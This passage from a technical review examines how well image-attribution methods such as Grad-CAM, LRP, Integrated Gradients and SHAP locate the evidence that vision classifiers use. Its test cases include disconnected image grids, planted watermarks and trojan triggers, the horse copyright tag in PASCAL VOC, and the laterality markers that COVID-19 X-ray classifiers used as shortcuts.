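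For any given position, about half of the random networks give a score of zero, so the theorem doesn't imply that every such network highlights the lower half. It also doesn't cover trained networks, which is why the researchers needed the VGG experiment. But it is consistent with the result for the trained network, where Grad-CAM highlights places with activity whether or not the classifier uses them. A black strip would be an exception in the theorem's network, because without biases the activations there would be zero.

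*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, repeats the theorem and the experiment with the same numbers. It was presented in 2025 at IJCAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, in a track for the best papers from other conferences.

### Four photographs and one connected cell

A dead zone at the bottom tests one fixed strip. Rao, Böhle and Schiele built grids in which the disconnected region can be in different places, and used these grids to test methods from all three families.

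Grid tests existed before. In the Grid Pointing Game, a researcher puts four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid, runs the whole grid through the network and calculates a localization score for each class:

localization score = positive attribution in the cell with that class / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. But all four photographs can influence every logit, so the score can penalize a correct map. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dogs of different breeds in opposite cells. Features of one dog affected the logit for the other breed, so a map that highlighted both dogs may have been right.

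Their stricter setting, DiFull, is the grid described in the first section, which has separate classification heads, but each photograph also passes through the convolutional layers separately. The researchers chose photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence and put two of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells. Like the second animal in the dead zone, the bottom-right photograph contains many of the right features for the top-left head but has no connection to its logit.

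Covering up the other photographs would not be enough, because the network could still respond to the covered areas.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the 2022 tests from VGG11 and ResNet-18 to seven networks, including VGG19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. It plotted the distribution of scores for 2,000 maps per method in each setting.

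| Methods | Localization on DiFull |
|---|---|
| Gradient map, Guided Backprop, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Close to 1 at every layer |
| Occlusion | Close to 1, slightly lower at later layers |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | Below 1 even at the last layer; highlights both photographs of the class |
| Layer-CAM | Close to 1; weights each position separately |
| RISE | Poor; noisy for about half of the images |

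A Grad-CAM map that split its scores equally between the two photographs of the same class would have a localization score of 0.5. Grad-CAM did better on the ordinary grid, which has no repeated class.

RISE fails because it credits a disconnected pixel whenever a random mask leaves that pixel visible together with pixels that matter. When the masks are weighted by class probability, the disconnected pixel's score is roughly the average probability over all masks rather than zero, so its brightness is meaningful only relative to that of other pixels.

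The gradient methods scored well, but they could hardly fail, because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero. The same methods highlighted the null block in BlockMNIST, which *was* connected to the output.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers normally use Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer, where it explains only the short final part of the network, but trace gradient × input all the way back to the pixels. Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method to the pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

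On the ordinary grid, most of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage disappeared. At the pixels, the gradient methods were almost as likely to give positive scores to the other three photographs as to the correct one. At the last layer, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients were about as good as Grad-CAM. Because these two methods also don't highlight disconnected cells, the researchers recommend using them at that layer instead of Grad-CAM when a coarse map is enough. Gradient × input at the last layer is the same calculation as HiResCAM, so the two groups reached the same remedy in different ways.

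When applied to the pixels, Grad-CAM and most related methods traced the outlines in all four VGG19 photographs regardless of the class, and their median localization scores were below the 0.25 that a uniform map scores. A map from an early layer can therefore be full of irrelevant outlines even though the same method locates the object well at the last layer.

Blurring helped the pixel-level maps. Rao and colleagues smoothed the Integrated Gradients maps with a wide kernel and compared their localization scores with those of last-layer Grad-CAM. The rank correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.48 for ResNet-152 and from 0.30 to 0.78 for VGG19, where the two methods tended to succeed and fail on the same images. But blurring also moved some attribution across the boundaries between cells, which slightly worsened the results on DiFull. Enlarging a coarse map can move attribution across boundaries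 too, so a thin highlight just inside a disconnected region may come from blurring or enlargement rather than from the attribution rule.

### Averaging maps over many images

A single map mixes the effects of the method with those of the photograph, so Rao and colleagues averaged maps to separate the two. They sorted all the maps for the top-left cell by localization score and divided them into six groups: the best 2%, the next 3%, two groups of 45% each, then 3% and the worst 2%. They then averaged the maps within each group. The groups at the ends are small so that rare successes and failures remain visible after averaging.

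On DiFull, the averaged gradient × input maps were bright only in the top-left cell, while the averaged Grad-CAM maps were bright in the top-left and bottom-right cells. The RISE maps were noisy in the worse half of the groups.

The researchers say Grad-CAM's attributions concentrate at two "corners", by which they mean whole quarters of the grid, each containing a photograph. They report no bright or dark frame along the image border. Averaging should be a good way to find one, since a frame in the same place would remain while the content of the photographs blurred out. In DiFull, any marks from zero padding should also appear as a cross through the middle of the grid, because each photograph passes through the network with its own padding. The lack of a report is only weak evidence against a border effect, because the researchers were studying how attribution was divided between cells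 and did not measure the borders.

In a variant called DiPart, which gives each photograph its own head but runs the whole grid through the convolutional layers together, gradient maps for the top-left photograph extended slightly into its neighbours. The pixels in this narrow strip can influence the top-left head's output, because the receptive fields along the boundary cover pixels on both sides.

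### LRP and a connection that cancels out

LRP had the best overall localization scores in the 2023 tests, but only with certain rules, including the one with α = 1 and β = 0 in most of the convolutional layers. Rao and colleagues then showed that rewriting the network without changing what it computes can make this rule assign almost all of the relevance to a disconnected region.

They inserted an extra layer with two additional units. One adds up the activations from the disconnected photographs, and the other computes the same sum with a minus sign. The next layer adds the two, so they cancel for every possible image. For example, suppose the connected photograph has an activation of 2 and the disconnected ones add up to 10. The logit is

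y = 2 + 10 − 10 = 2

The α = 1, β = 0 rule divides the relevance of 2 among only the positive contributions, 2 and 10, in proportion to their size. The connected photograph gets 0.33 and the disconnected ones get 1.67, or 83% of the total. Gradient × input gives the disconnected photographs zero because the gradients along the two paths cancel.

Trained networks contain many positive and negative contributions that partly cancel. An attribution rule that drops the negative ones does not account for this cancellation, so a bright corner in the map may mark evidence that another part of the network subtracted.

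### How unusual are these networks?

One objection is that nobody uses classifiers with severed connections, so errors on them may not matter in practice. Rao and colleagues raise it themselves, describing DiFull as a "constructed setting", and answer that the more natural DiPart gave similar results. Taimeskhanov and colleagues answer that their masked network is realistic because it classifies ImageNet with reasonable accuracy. They add that they did not design it to fool any particular method, unlike earlier researchers who had fine-tuned networks to corrupt Grad-CAM maps.

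These answers are more convincing for some architectures than for others. VGG networks have separate weights for every position in the last feature map, so even an ordinary VGG can rely on a feature in the centre and largely disregard it in a corner. The mask is an extreme case because it cuts some of these connections entirely. In both cases, Grad-CAM averages over the differences between positions. Draelos and Carin found mismatches in networks with position-specific weights and no cut connections.

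The objection is stronger for a normal ResNet, which gives all positions equal weight. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 in each of two cells. If the logit is the average of the two, each cell has a gradient of 0.5, and the Grad-CAM map is (2, 2), which is correct. If DiFull connects only the first cell, the gradients are 1 and 0. Their average is still 0.5 and the map is still (2, 2), but cutting the connection has made the map wrong, because half the attribution is now on a cell that can't affect the logit. The result proves that Grad-CAM can't distinguish the positions a classifier uses from those it doesn't, but an unmodified ResNet uses all positions equally at this layer.

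Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. On DiFull, for example, a map that highlighted only the outermost ring of the connected photograph would get a perfect localization score of 1.

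## Images with planted watermarks and triggers

Cutting connections shows whether a method highlights pixels that can't matter. To test whether it also highlights pixels that do matter, researchers add a mark to the training images and control how strongly it correlates with the class. In February 2026, *Feature salience* used such marks to question whether attribution maps reveal what a network has learned.

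### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128×128 pixels, and made three training sets. In the first, a pale, translucent logo with some text lay across the top of 80% of the dog photographs but only 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, half of the images in each class had the watermark, so it did not help to predict the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five sets of initial weights.

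The next table shows how well the networks distinguished dogs from cats. Each figure is the chance, in percent, that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so guessing would give 50.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with class-linked watermarks | Tested with unrelated watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Unrelated | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
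| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row had learned the shortcut, since they did much worse once the watermark stopped indicating a dog. The networks in the last row were trained without watermarks, but watermarks still made them perform worse. They did worst when most of the dog images had one, which suggests that the watermark pushed their scores towards "cat".

The researchers then mapped every test photograph with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the watermark is no brighter than the rest of the map. Its logo and text cover 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means that they receive 24% of the total score. These are the average ratios for cat photographs with the watermark:

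| Method | Class-linked in training | Unrelated in training | None in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-epsilon | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = −1 | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Gradient SHAP is related to Integrated Gradients and takes gradients at random points between a baseline and noisy copies of the image. Without the watermark, the ratios for the same area of the same photographs were between 0.99 and 1.24.

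The watermark is bright in all three columns, and brightest for the networks trained on images without watermarks. If the maps mainly showed which features the networks had learned to connect with a class, the first column should stand out. Putting the watermark in random places gave similar results.

### What the percentages mean

*Feature salience* summarises these results with R², the share of the variation in a set of numbers that one factor accounts for. R² is 0 if the factor does not help predict the numbers and 1 if it predicts them exactly.

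For example, a network trained on class-linked watermarks might have a ratio of 2.2 with the watermark and 1.2 without it, and a network trained on unrelated watermarks might have ratios of 2.0 and 1.0. The average of the four numbers is 1.6, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 1.04. Replacing each number with the average of its group shows how much of this variation each factor accounts for. Grouping by whether the image has a watermark gives 2.1, 1.1, 2.1 and 1.1, whose squared distances from 1.6 add up to 1.00, so the watermark's presence accounts for 1.00/1.04, or 96%, of the variation. Grouping by training gives 1.7, 1.7, 1.5 and 1.5, whose squared distances add up to 0.04, so training accounts for 4%.

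In the real data, which also vary from photograph to photograph, the watermark's presence accounted for between 45% (Deconvnet) and 67% (LRP-epsilon) of the variation. Whether training had linked the watermark to the class accounted for only 2% or 3%.

Training can make a noticeable difference even when R² is small. The 3% comes from a comparison that includes photographs without the watermark, where training made little difference to the ratio. With LRP at α = 2, adding the watermark to a cat photograph raised the ratio about 40% more for networks that had learned the shortcut than for those trained on unrelated watermarks (1.10 against 0.79). With Integrated Gradients, the increase was 13% larger (0.78 against 0.69). But someone with only one network can't make this comparison, and a map with a ratio of 1.77 looks much like one with a ratio of 2.11.

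Whether a network was trained on unrelated watermarks or none at all also accounted for 10% to 33% of the variation, so the paper's claim that what a model learned plays "a negligible role" is too strong. The bright watermarks in the last column may even be faithful, because the watermark changed those networks' outputs. The experiment better supports the conclusion that a bright watermark doesn't show that the network has learned to associate it with a class.

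### Outlines and bright pixels

The researchers compared the maps with the output of a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that finds outlines in an image. For each pixel, the filter adds the values of the four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. In a uniform area the result is 0. For a pixel of 0.3 with three neighbours of 0.3 and one of 0.8, the result is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.5.

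The Laplace filter doesn't use a network, but its ratio for cat photographs was 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it. This is close to the results of four of the five attribution methods on networks trained with unrelated watermarks. Even the photograph, used as its own attribution map, had a ratio of 1.40. But similar averages don't prove that the methods work like a Laplace filter. The ratio for LRP with α = 2 ranged from 1.77 to 3.18 depending on the training, while the filter's result is the same for every network.

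A watermark that lightens the image adds outlines and increases pixel values, and either change could raise the watermark's score. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained new networks on the same pictures with white stored as 0 and black as 1. The new networks were about as accurate as the old ones, and the Laplace filter's absolute values did not change.

In Gradient SHAP and LRP-epsilon maps, the watermark now made its area darker instead of brighter. Integrated Gradients maps showed the same change, except for networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible shift. In maps from Deconvnet and LRP with α = 2, the watermark still made its area brighter.

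The methods whose results reversed all multiply by the pixel value or nearly do so. In the reversed results, the watermark lowers the pixel values instead of raising them.

*Feature salience* calls both effects "salience", but they are different faults. A white watermark is equally conspicuous to people under either encoding, so conspicuousness alone can't explain why its score rises under one and falls under the other. The paper concludes that pixel values mattered more than outlines for most of the methods.

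A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, had a similar result. Brightening a whole image increased the share of attribution that went to its lightness values, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training. Deconvnet was again the exception. Both experiments used one basic type of convolutional network and the methods' default settings, so results may differ with other networks or settings.

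*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It describes horse and zebra classifiers trained with different proportions of watermarked images and mapped with LRP-Z on the same fully watermarked test set, so differences between their maps must come from the networks. When 25% of the training images had the watermark, it ranked about 2.3 on average among 12 image segments, although removing it changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. In the most extreme network, which had learned nothing but the watermark, the rank was 1.5 and the change was 50 points. The rank followed the training but was a poor guide to how much the network relied on the watermark.

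### Artifacts that a network has to use

The cat and dog networks could still recognise the animals, so we can't say how much of a correct map should lie on the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues had already avoided this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They criticise an earlier test that gave dogs and birds class-specific backgrounds and assumed the network must be using the background. A network they trained on those images could also classify them accurately from the animals alone.

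They therefore made the original content useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, assigned the labels at random, and added an artifact to every image with the positive label. A network can't beat chance using the birds alone, so one that is right more than 95% of the time must be using the artifact.

There were five kinds of artifact:

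- blur everywhere outside a central circle
- a darker centre
- a vertical stripe with altered colours
- a vertical stripe with random pixels
- a watermark with the text "IMG" and four digits, placed at random within a rectangle

For each artifact, the researchers marked the region it could affect and calculated what percentage of the map's absolute scores lay inside that region. They used the same region for images without the artifact, because a network can also recognise the negative class by the artifact's absence. A correct map should score close to 100%, while a random map would score about the region's share of the image. For the blur, the region includes the whole border, so a correct map would be bright there.

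Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. None of the five attribution methods consistently came close to 100% on them.

SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of the attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and Zhou and colleagues used its gradient version. It worked best on watermarks, where the share inside the region rose as the network became more accurate during training and as the text became larger. The effect of text size is unfortunate, since people need the most help with marks that are hard to see.

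The gradient map, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME showed only weak or noisy increases as accuracy rose, and no consistent trend with visibility. (LIME hides groups of neighbouring pixels in different combinations and fits a linear model to the results.) The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and outputs the negative class by default if it finds none. A method like LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one.

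They also make the birds informative again by keeping each original label with probability r. The Shapley value then gives a minimum for the artifact's share of the attribution. In an example with r = 0.8, the network is always right, whereas accuracy without any information is 50%. The artifact raises accuracy by 50 points on its own and by at least 20 points if the birds are already available, for an average of at least 35. The birds add at most 30 points on their own and none if the artifact is already available, for an average of at most 15. The artifact should therefore receive at least 35/50, or 70%, of the attribution. In general, the minimum is 1.5 − r.

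For watermarks, SHAP's percentage fell as r rose, as expected. The gradient map also followed the predicted range, but only for images that contained the watermark. For the other artifacts, even SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did not show this pattern. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the methods than the test with random labels, because the formula divides up the network's accuracy, while the maps divide up its output for one image.

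Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" of an attribution method before relying on it, by training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the method highlights that feature.

### Triggers and a blank map

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted marks that made a network give the wrong answer. Such a hidden response is called a trojan, and the mark that sets it off is called a trigger. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to label any photograph with a smiley-face emoji added as "bullfrog", for instance, and any photograph with a clownfish added as "albatross". The triggers were 64×64-pixel patches in 224×224-pixel photographs. They blurred the edges of the patches so that the network would not just learn to respond to sharp outlines. Each trigger worked on at least 85% of the photographs it was meant to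 affect.

They then tested 16 attribution methods from Captum on 100 photographs with triggers. The correct map had the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Each method was scored by the L1 distance between its map and the correct one, which is the sum or average of the absolute differences at each pixel, so lower is better. They also scored the output of an edge detector and an all-zero map, neither of which depended on the network.

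Most of the methods beat the edge detector most of the time. Only occlusion consistently beat the blank map.

The second result is less damning than it sounds, because the L1 distance strongly favours a blank map when the trigger is small. The patch covers 4,096 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 8%. A blank map is wrong by 1 at each of these pixels and correct everywhere else, so its total distance is 4,096. A map that scores 0.8 throughout the patch and 0.1 elsewhere would show the trigger clearly, but its distance is 4,096 × 0.2 + 46,080 × 0.1 = 819 + 4,608 = 5,427, which is worse than the blank map's.

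There are 11.25 background pixels for every trigger pixel, so a map outperforms the blank one only if it is more than 11.25 times as bright in the trigger area as in the background. For a 16×16 trigger, the factor would be 195.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a map can be informative without matching the trigger exactly. They add that a blank map is still a weak baseline, because a map with a single bright pixel inside the trigger would beat it. However, this is true only if the rest of the map is completely dark, and few attribution methods produce such maps.

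In a later version of the study, Casper and colleagues replaced the L1 distance with the correlation between each map and the correct one, and added a VGG19. Correlation depends on the pattern of scores and not on overall brightness, so the map with 0.8 and 0.1 would get a perfect 1. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, though five others, including the gradient map and LIME, were slightly better than the edge detector on average. So occlusion's good result doesn't depend on the L1 distance, but the finding that most methods beat an edge detector apparently does. An edge detector marks outlines all over a photograph, and the L1 distance penalises every one of them, so a method could have beaten the detector just by producing a fainter map.

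Occlusion suits this task because covering the emoji removes what made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion can have trouble with very small or large features and with sets of features. For example, if a photograph contained two emojis, covering only one might not change the answer.

*Auditing Visualizations* (2022) notes that when Lin and others tested seven attribution methods on trojans, most failed to locate the trigger. It contrasts this result with its own findings, but adds that Lin's trojans were more sophisticated.

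### Highlighting an unused mark and missing a used one

An attribution method can highlight a mark that the network doesn't use, or miss one that it does. The first error may lead someone to retrain a sound network. *Feature salience* warns that if the mark is only a suppressor, a "correction" could make the network less accurate. The second error leaves a shortcut in place, and the network may fail when the mark is missing.

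The studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Casper and colleagues measured how well the methods found marks that the networks used. Their image tests included no marks that the networks had learned to ignore, so a method that highlighted every added mark would have scored well. This may explain why the gradient version of SHAP did best in their comparison but still highlighted unrelated watermarks in *Feature salience*. Zhou and colleagues do say that a method should not highlight marks that the network ignores, and give the example of a white border added to random images.

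One of the trojans could be used to test for both errors on the same network. Casper and colleagues trained the network to label a wallet with a green star on it as an orangutan, but to label other photographs with the star correctly. A good map should highlight the star on a wallet and leave it mostly dark in the other photographs.

Interpreting a highlighted watermark requires knowing how often the method misses watermarks that networks rely on and how often it highlights ones they don't. Suppose 10 out of 100 networks rely on a watermark. Method A highlights it in 9 of these and in 45 of the other 90. Only 9 of the 54 highlighted watermarks, or one in six, are real shortcuts, compared with 1 of the 46 that aren't highlighted. Method B highlights the watermark in 3 of the 10 networks and in none of the others, so every watermark it highlights is a real shortcut, but it misses the other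 7 shortcuts. Method A would score better on a test that measured only misses.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that attribution methods detected visible marks such as text tags and stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less effective at detecting a blurred background. The methods also tended to suggest that a network depended on a mark when it did not.

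If someone already knows about a mark, they can measure its effect more directly by comparing the network's predictions for the same image with and without it, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Attribution maps would be most useful for marks that nobody suspects, but the evidence on those is mixed. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* questions whether the methods can reliably detect them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that the methods' output contains significant information about whether a network relies on a spurious mark, even if nobody knows the mark in advance. The two findings are compatible, because a statistical comparison of many maps can pick up differences that a person looking at one map would miss.

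## Classifiers that did rely on the image border

In PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs long used to compare image classifiers, about a fifth of the horse photographs have a small copyright tag at the bottom or in the bottom-left corner. These tags are an unintended shortcut for recognising horses. The photographs came from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had such tags, as Samek and Müller (2019) explain in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The organisers and participants of the PASCAL competition overlooked the tags for years.

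### The tag on the horse photographs

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found the tags while comparing a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier, which isn't a neural network, describes many small patches of a photograph, summarises the descriptions in a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector, and computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class. The two classifiers were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

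For one photograph, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector map showed almost all the relevance on the tag in the bottom-left corner. The average of the Fisher vector maps for the class was also bright in that corner.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, confirmed this reliance by editing photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. They also placed a sports car in a picture of a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier found no horse until they added the tag. The car is the stronger test because removing a tag might lower the horse score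 by damaging the photograph, whereas damage from adding one is unlikely to make the classifier detect a horse.

The classifier's design probably made the shortcut easier to learn. It computes separate Fisher vectors for the whole image, three strips and four quarters, so it can weight a pattern heavily in the bottom-left quarter and lightly elsewhere. The content and architecture explanations therefore both apply to this bright corner.

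Four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, so the tag can't account for all of the Fisher vector classifier's success. In many of the untagged photographs, the classifier responded to the hurdles at riding competitions. Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared how many horses each classifier found in photographs with and without a given feature. The Fisher vector classifier found considerably more when the tag was present, while the network was largely unaffected. Both classifiers seemed to benefit from hurdles, although the network's maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees instead. This comparison can mislead, because hurdles tend to appear with horses in a particular pose. Painting out the hurdles would separate their effect from that of the pose.

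### Grouping the maps of a whole dataset

A person can't look carefully at thousands of maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person only has to examine the groups. It has four main steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, here 20×20, by adding up the scores in each cell of a grid.
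3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many separate groups there are.

The last step relies on the eigenvalues of a matrix, L = D − W. W contains a 1 for every pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and D has each map's number of links on its diagonal. Suppose there are six maps, three bright in the middle and three bright along the top and bottom, and each has links to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. If one link also connects the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. There is only one zero now, but the wide gap after the second eigenvalue still suggests two groups. (The researchers used a normalised version of L, which they read in the same way.)

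SpRAy found four groups of horse maps for the Fisher vector classifier. One group highlighted horses with riders, one highlighted hurdles, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The network's horse maps formed only one group. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, which covers very few pixels.

SpRAy finds recurring patterns in maps, whatever their cause. If an attribution rule created a bright frame only in photographs with black strips, those maps could form a group too. But if the classifier used a shortcut in the same way for every photograph, the shortcut might not produce a separate group.

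### Copied borders around aeroplanes

The researchers also used SpRAy to find a shortcut in the convolutional network, which had seemed the sounder classifier. They had earlier looked through its maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong. The eigenvalues for the "aeroplane" class had unusually large gaps, and one small group of maps was bright along the top and bottom borders of the image.

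The network had been trained on ImageNet, and the researchers trained it further on PASCAL VOC 2012. It needed square inputs, so they scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the missing area by copying the outermost pixels outwards, and cut out squares of 227×227 pixels. A 4:3 photograph becomes 256×192 pixels. If the copied rows are divided equally between top and bottom, the central square contains about 17 of them at each end, which together cover 15% of the square. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, these strips are usually plain blue.

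The bright strips alone were weak evidence that the classifier relied on the border, because the researchers had used LRP with α = 2 and β = −1, a rule whose maps can look much the same for different classes. They therefore changed how they made the photographs square and recorded the "aeroplane" score.

For photographs of aeroplanes, every alternative to copied borders lowered the average score. Random noise lowered it most. It also removed the highlight from the strips and left the middle of the map almost unchanged. Sky blue lowered the average score less than a random uniform colour or cropping the photograph to a square did, and in two examples it slightly raised the score.

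Noise might have lowered the score simply because the network had never seen such borders, but the results for photographs *without* aeroplanes are harder to explain this way. In those, sky-blue strips raised the "aeroplane" score, while noise, mirrored image content and cropping lowered it. If the network had responded to the border regardless of its content, the colour of the strips should not have mattered. Uniform strips had a larger effect at the top and bottom of about 3,800 wide photographs than at the sides of about 900 upright ones. This fits the researchers' explanation that a camera pointed at the sky leaves buildings and trees out of the picture.

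So the highlighted strips did contribute to the score, but they were not the network's main evidence, since most of the relevance in its aeroplane maps was on the aeroplanes. The researchers expect that a camera watching an empty sky could cause many false detections.

### Telling a shortcut from an artifact

Six changes help to show whether a highlighted border comes from the image's content, the model's architecture or the attribution rule, provided that one records the logit as well as the map.

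| Change | What the result can exclude | What can confound it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace what the border shows | If the logit depends on the replacement, the highlight is not purely an effect of position or of the attribution rule. If no replacement changes the logit, content is unlikely. | The replacement may look unfamiliar to the network, or the object may make up for the missing cue. |
| Change the strips added to make the image square | If the highlight disappears but the logit stays the same, content is unlikely. | Some methods multiply by pixel values, so a new colour changes their maps anyway. |
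| Crop the border and enlarge the rest | If the new border is highlighted whatever it shows, the old border's content was not the cause. | The object becomes larger, and useful background may be lost. |
| Move the object but keep the border | If the highlight follows the object, a fixed preference for one position is excluded. | Pasting leaves a seam, and the network may recognise objects less well away from the centre. |
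| Replace the weights with random numbers | If the highlight remains, it doesn't require a learned shortcut. If it disappears, causes that need no training are unlikely. | Noisy maps change easily, and the effects of padding that a network learns disappear as well. |
| Retrain without the suspected cue | If the highlight remains, that cue was not needed to produce it. | The new network may learn a different cue or detect traces of the removed one. |

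The first change is usually the most informative, because it needs no new network and directly tests whether the content matters. It should include a control, such as replacing equally large patches elsewhere in the image. Adding the suspected cue to images of other classes, as with the sports car, also helps, because the horse in an ordinary horse photograph may provide enough evidence to hide the effect of the tag.

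Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that a planted trigger has to override the evidence from the object, whereas a natural artifact almost always appears alongside that evidence and so influences the network much less. A small change in the logit therefore doesn't rule out that the network uses a suspected cue.

The simplest way to retrain the network is to leave out all images with the cue, but this also discards whatever else the network could learn from them. Anders and colleagues propose adding the cue to images of all classes during further training, so that it no longer indicates any of them. They also describe a way to suppress the cue's signal inside the network with little or no retraining. A fair comparison also needs a network retrained with the cue still in place, since two training runs can produce different maps by chance.

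### Markers on chest X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a medical case to which most of this procedure applies. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using the same kind of data as several published systems. The 408 positive images came mainly from figures in scientific publications, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Anything that distinguished the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

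The classifiers' maps often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. In one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs. The maps were made with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, in this case negative X-rays from the training data. A marker could therefore be highlighted partly because it differs from anything in those X-rays.

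To test the markers' effect without relying on the map, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap lowered the network's log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280, and raised them by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million.

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to the reported p-values, none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the markers did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Swapping markers between two X-rays from the same source would have been a better control, because a random patch of lung or shoulder is less conspicuous than a printed letter. But the marker swap moved each score towards the diagnosis associated with the new marker, lowering one and raising the other, and the conspicuousness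 of the markers would not explain that.

The swap rules out the possibility that the attribution rule highlighted a region with no effect on the output. It also makes an effect of position alone unlikely, because the output depended on which marker was present. Comparing the map with one from a randomised network would add little. An untrained network might well highlight a high-contrast letter too, but the swap would still have changed the log odds.

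DeGrave and colleagues also moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray into the top corners. Shoulders tended to reach the upper border in positive X-rays and were slightly lower in negative ones. The move raised the log odds by 6.57, more than all but four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners. The attribution map highlighted the shoulders only after the move. The network had therefore learned a combination of content and position, which a test that only erased the corners could have missed.

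The edits show that the markers and shoulders influenced individual predictions, but not how much of the overall accuracy came from shortcuts. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Some of the remaining half may also come from shortcuts, because some differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in the second dataset. Good results at a new hospital therefore don't rule out a shortcut.

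Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out the centre of each X-ray, including most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on the rest. The results were similar to those for complete images. The outer part therefore contained enough information to predict the labels, although a classifier trained on complete images would not necessarily use it.

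The best evidence for the retraining step comes from an earlier pneumonia study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). It used X-rays from two hospital systems, where 34.2% and 1.2% of the images showed pneumonia. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each.

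They then retrained their pneumonia network on samples in which the disease was equally common at both hospitals. The network could still recognise the hospital, but the hospital no longer predicted the diagnosis. This network did about as well at a third hospital system as on new images from the first two. Training on samples in which pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other improved the results on images from those two hospitals, but not at the third system. The researchers changed only how common the disease was, so the extra accuracy probably came from recognising the hospital. The comparison with the third system is imprecise, however, because it had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

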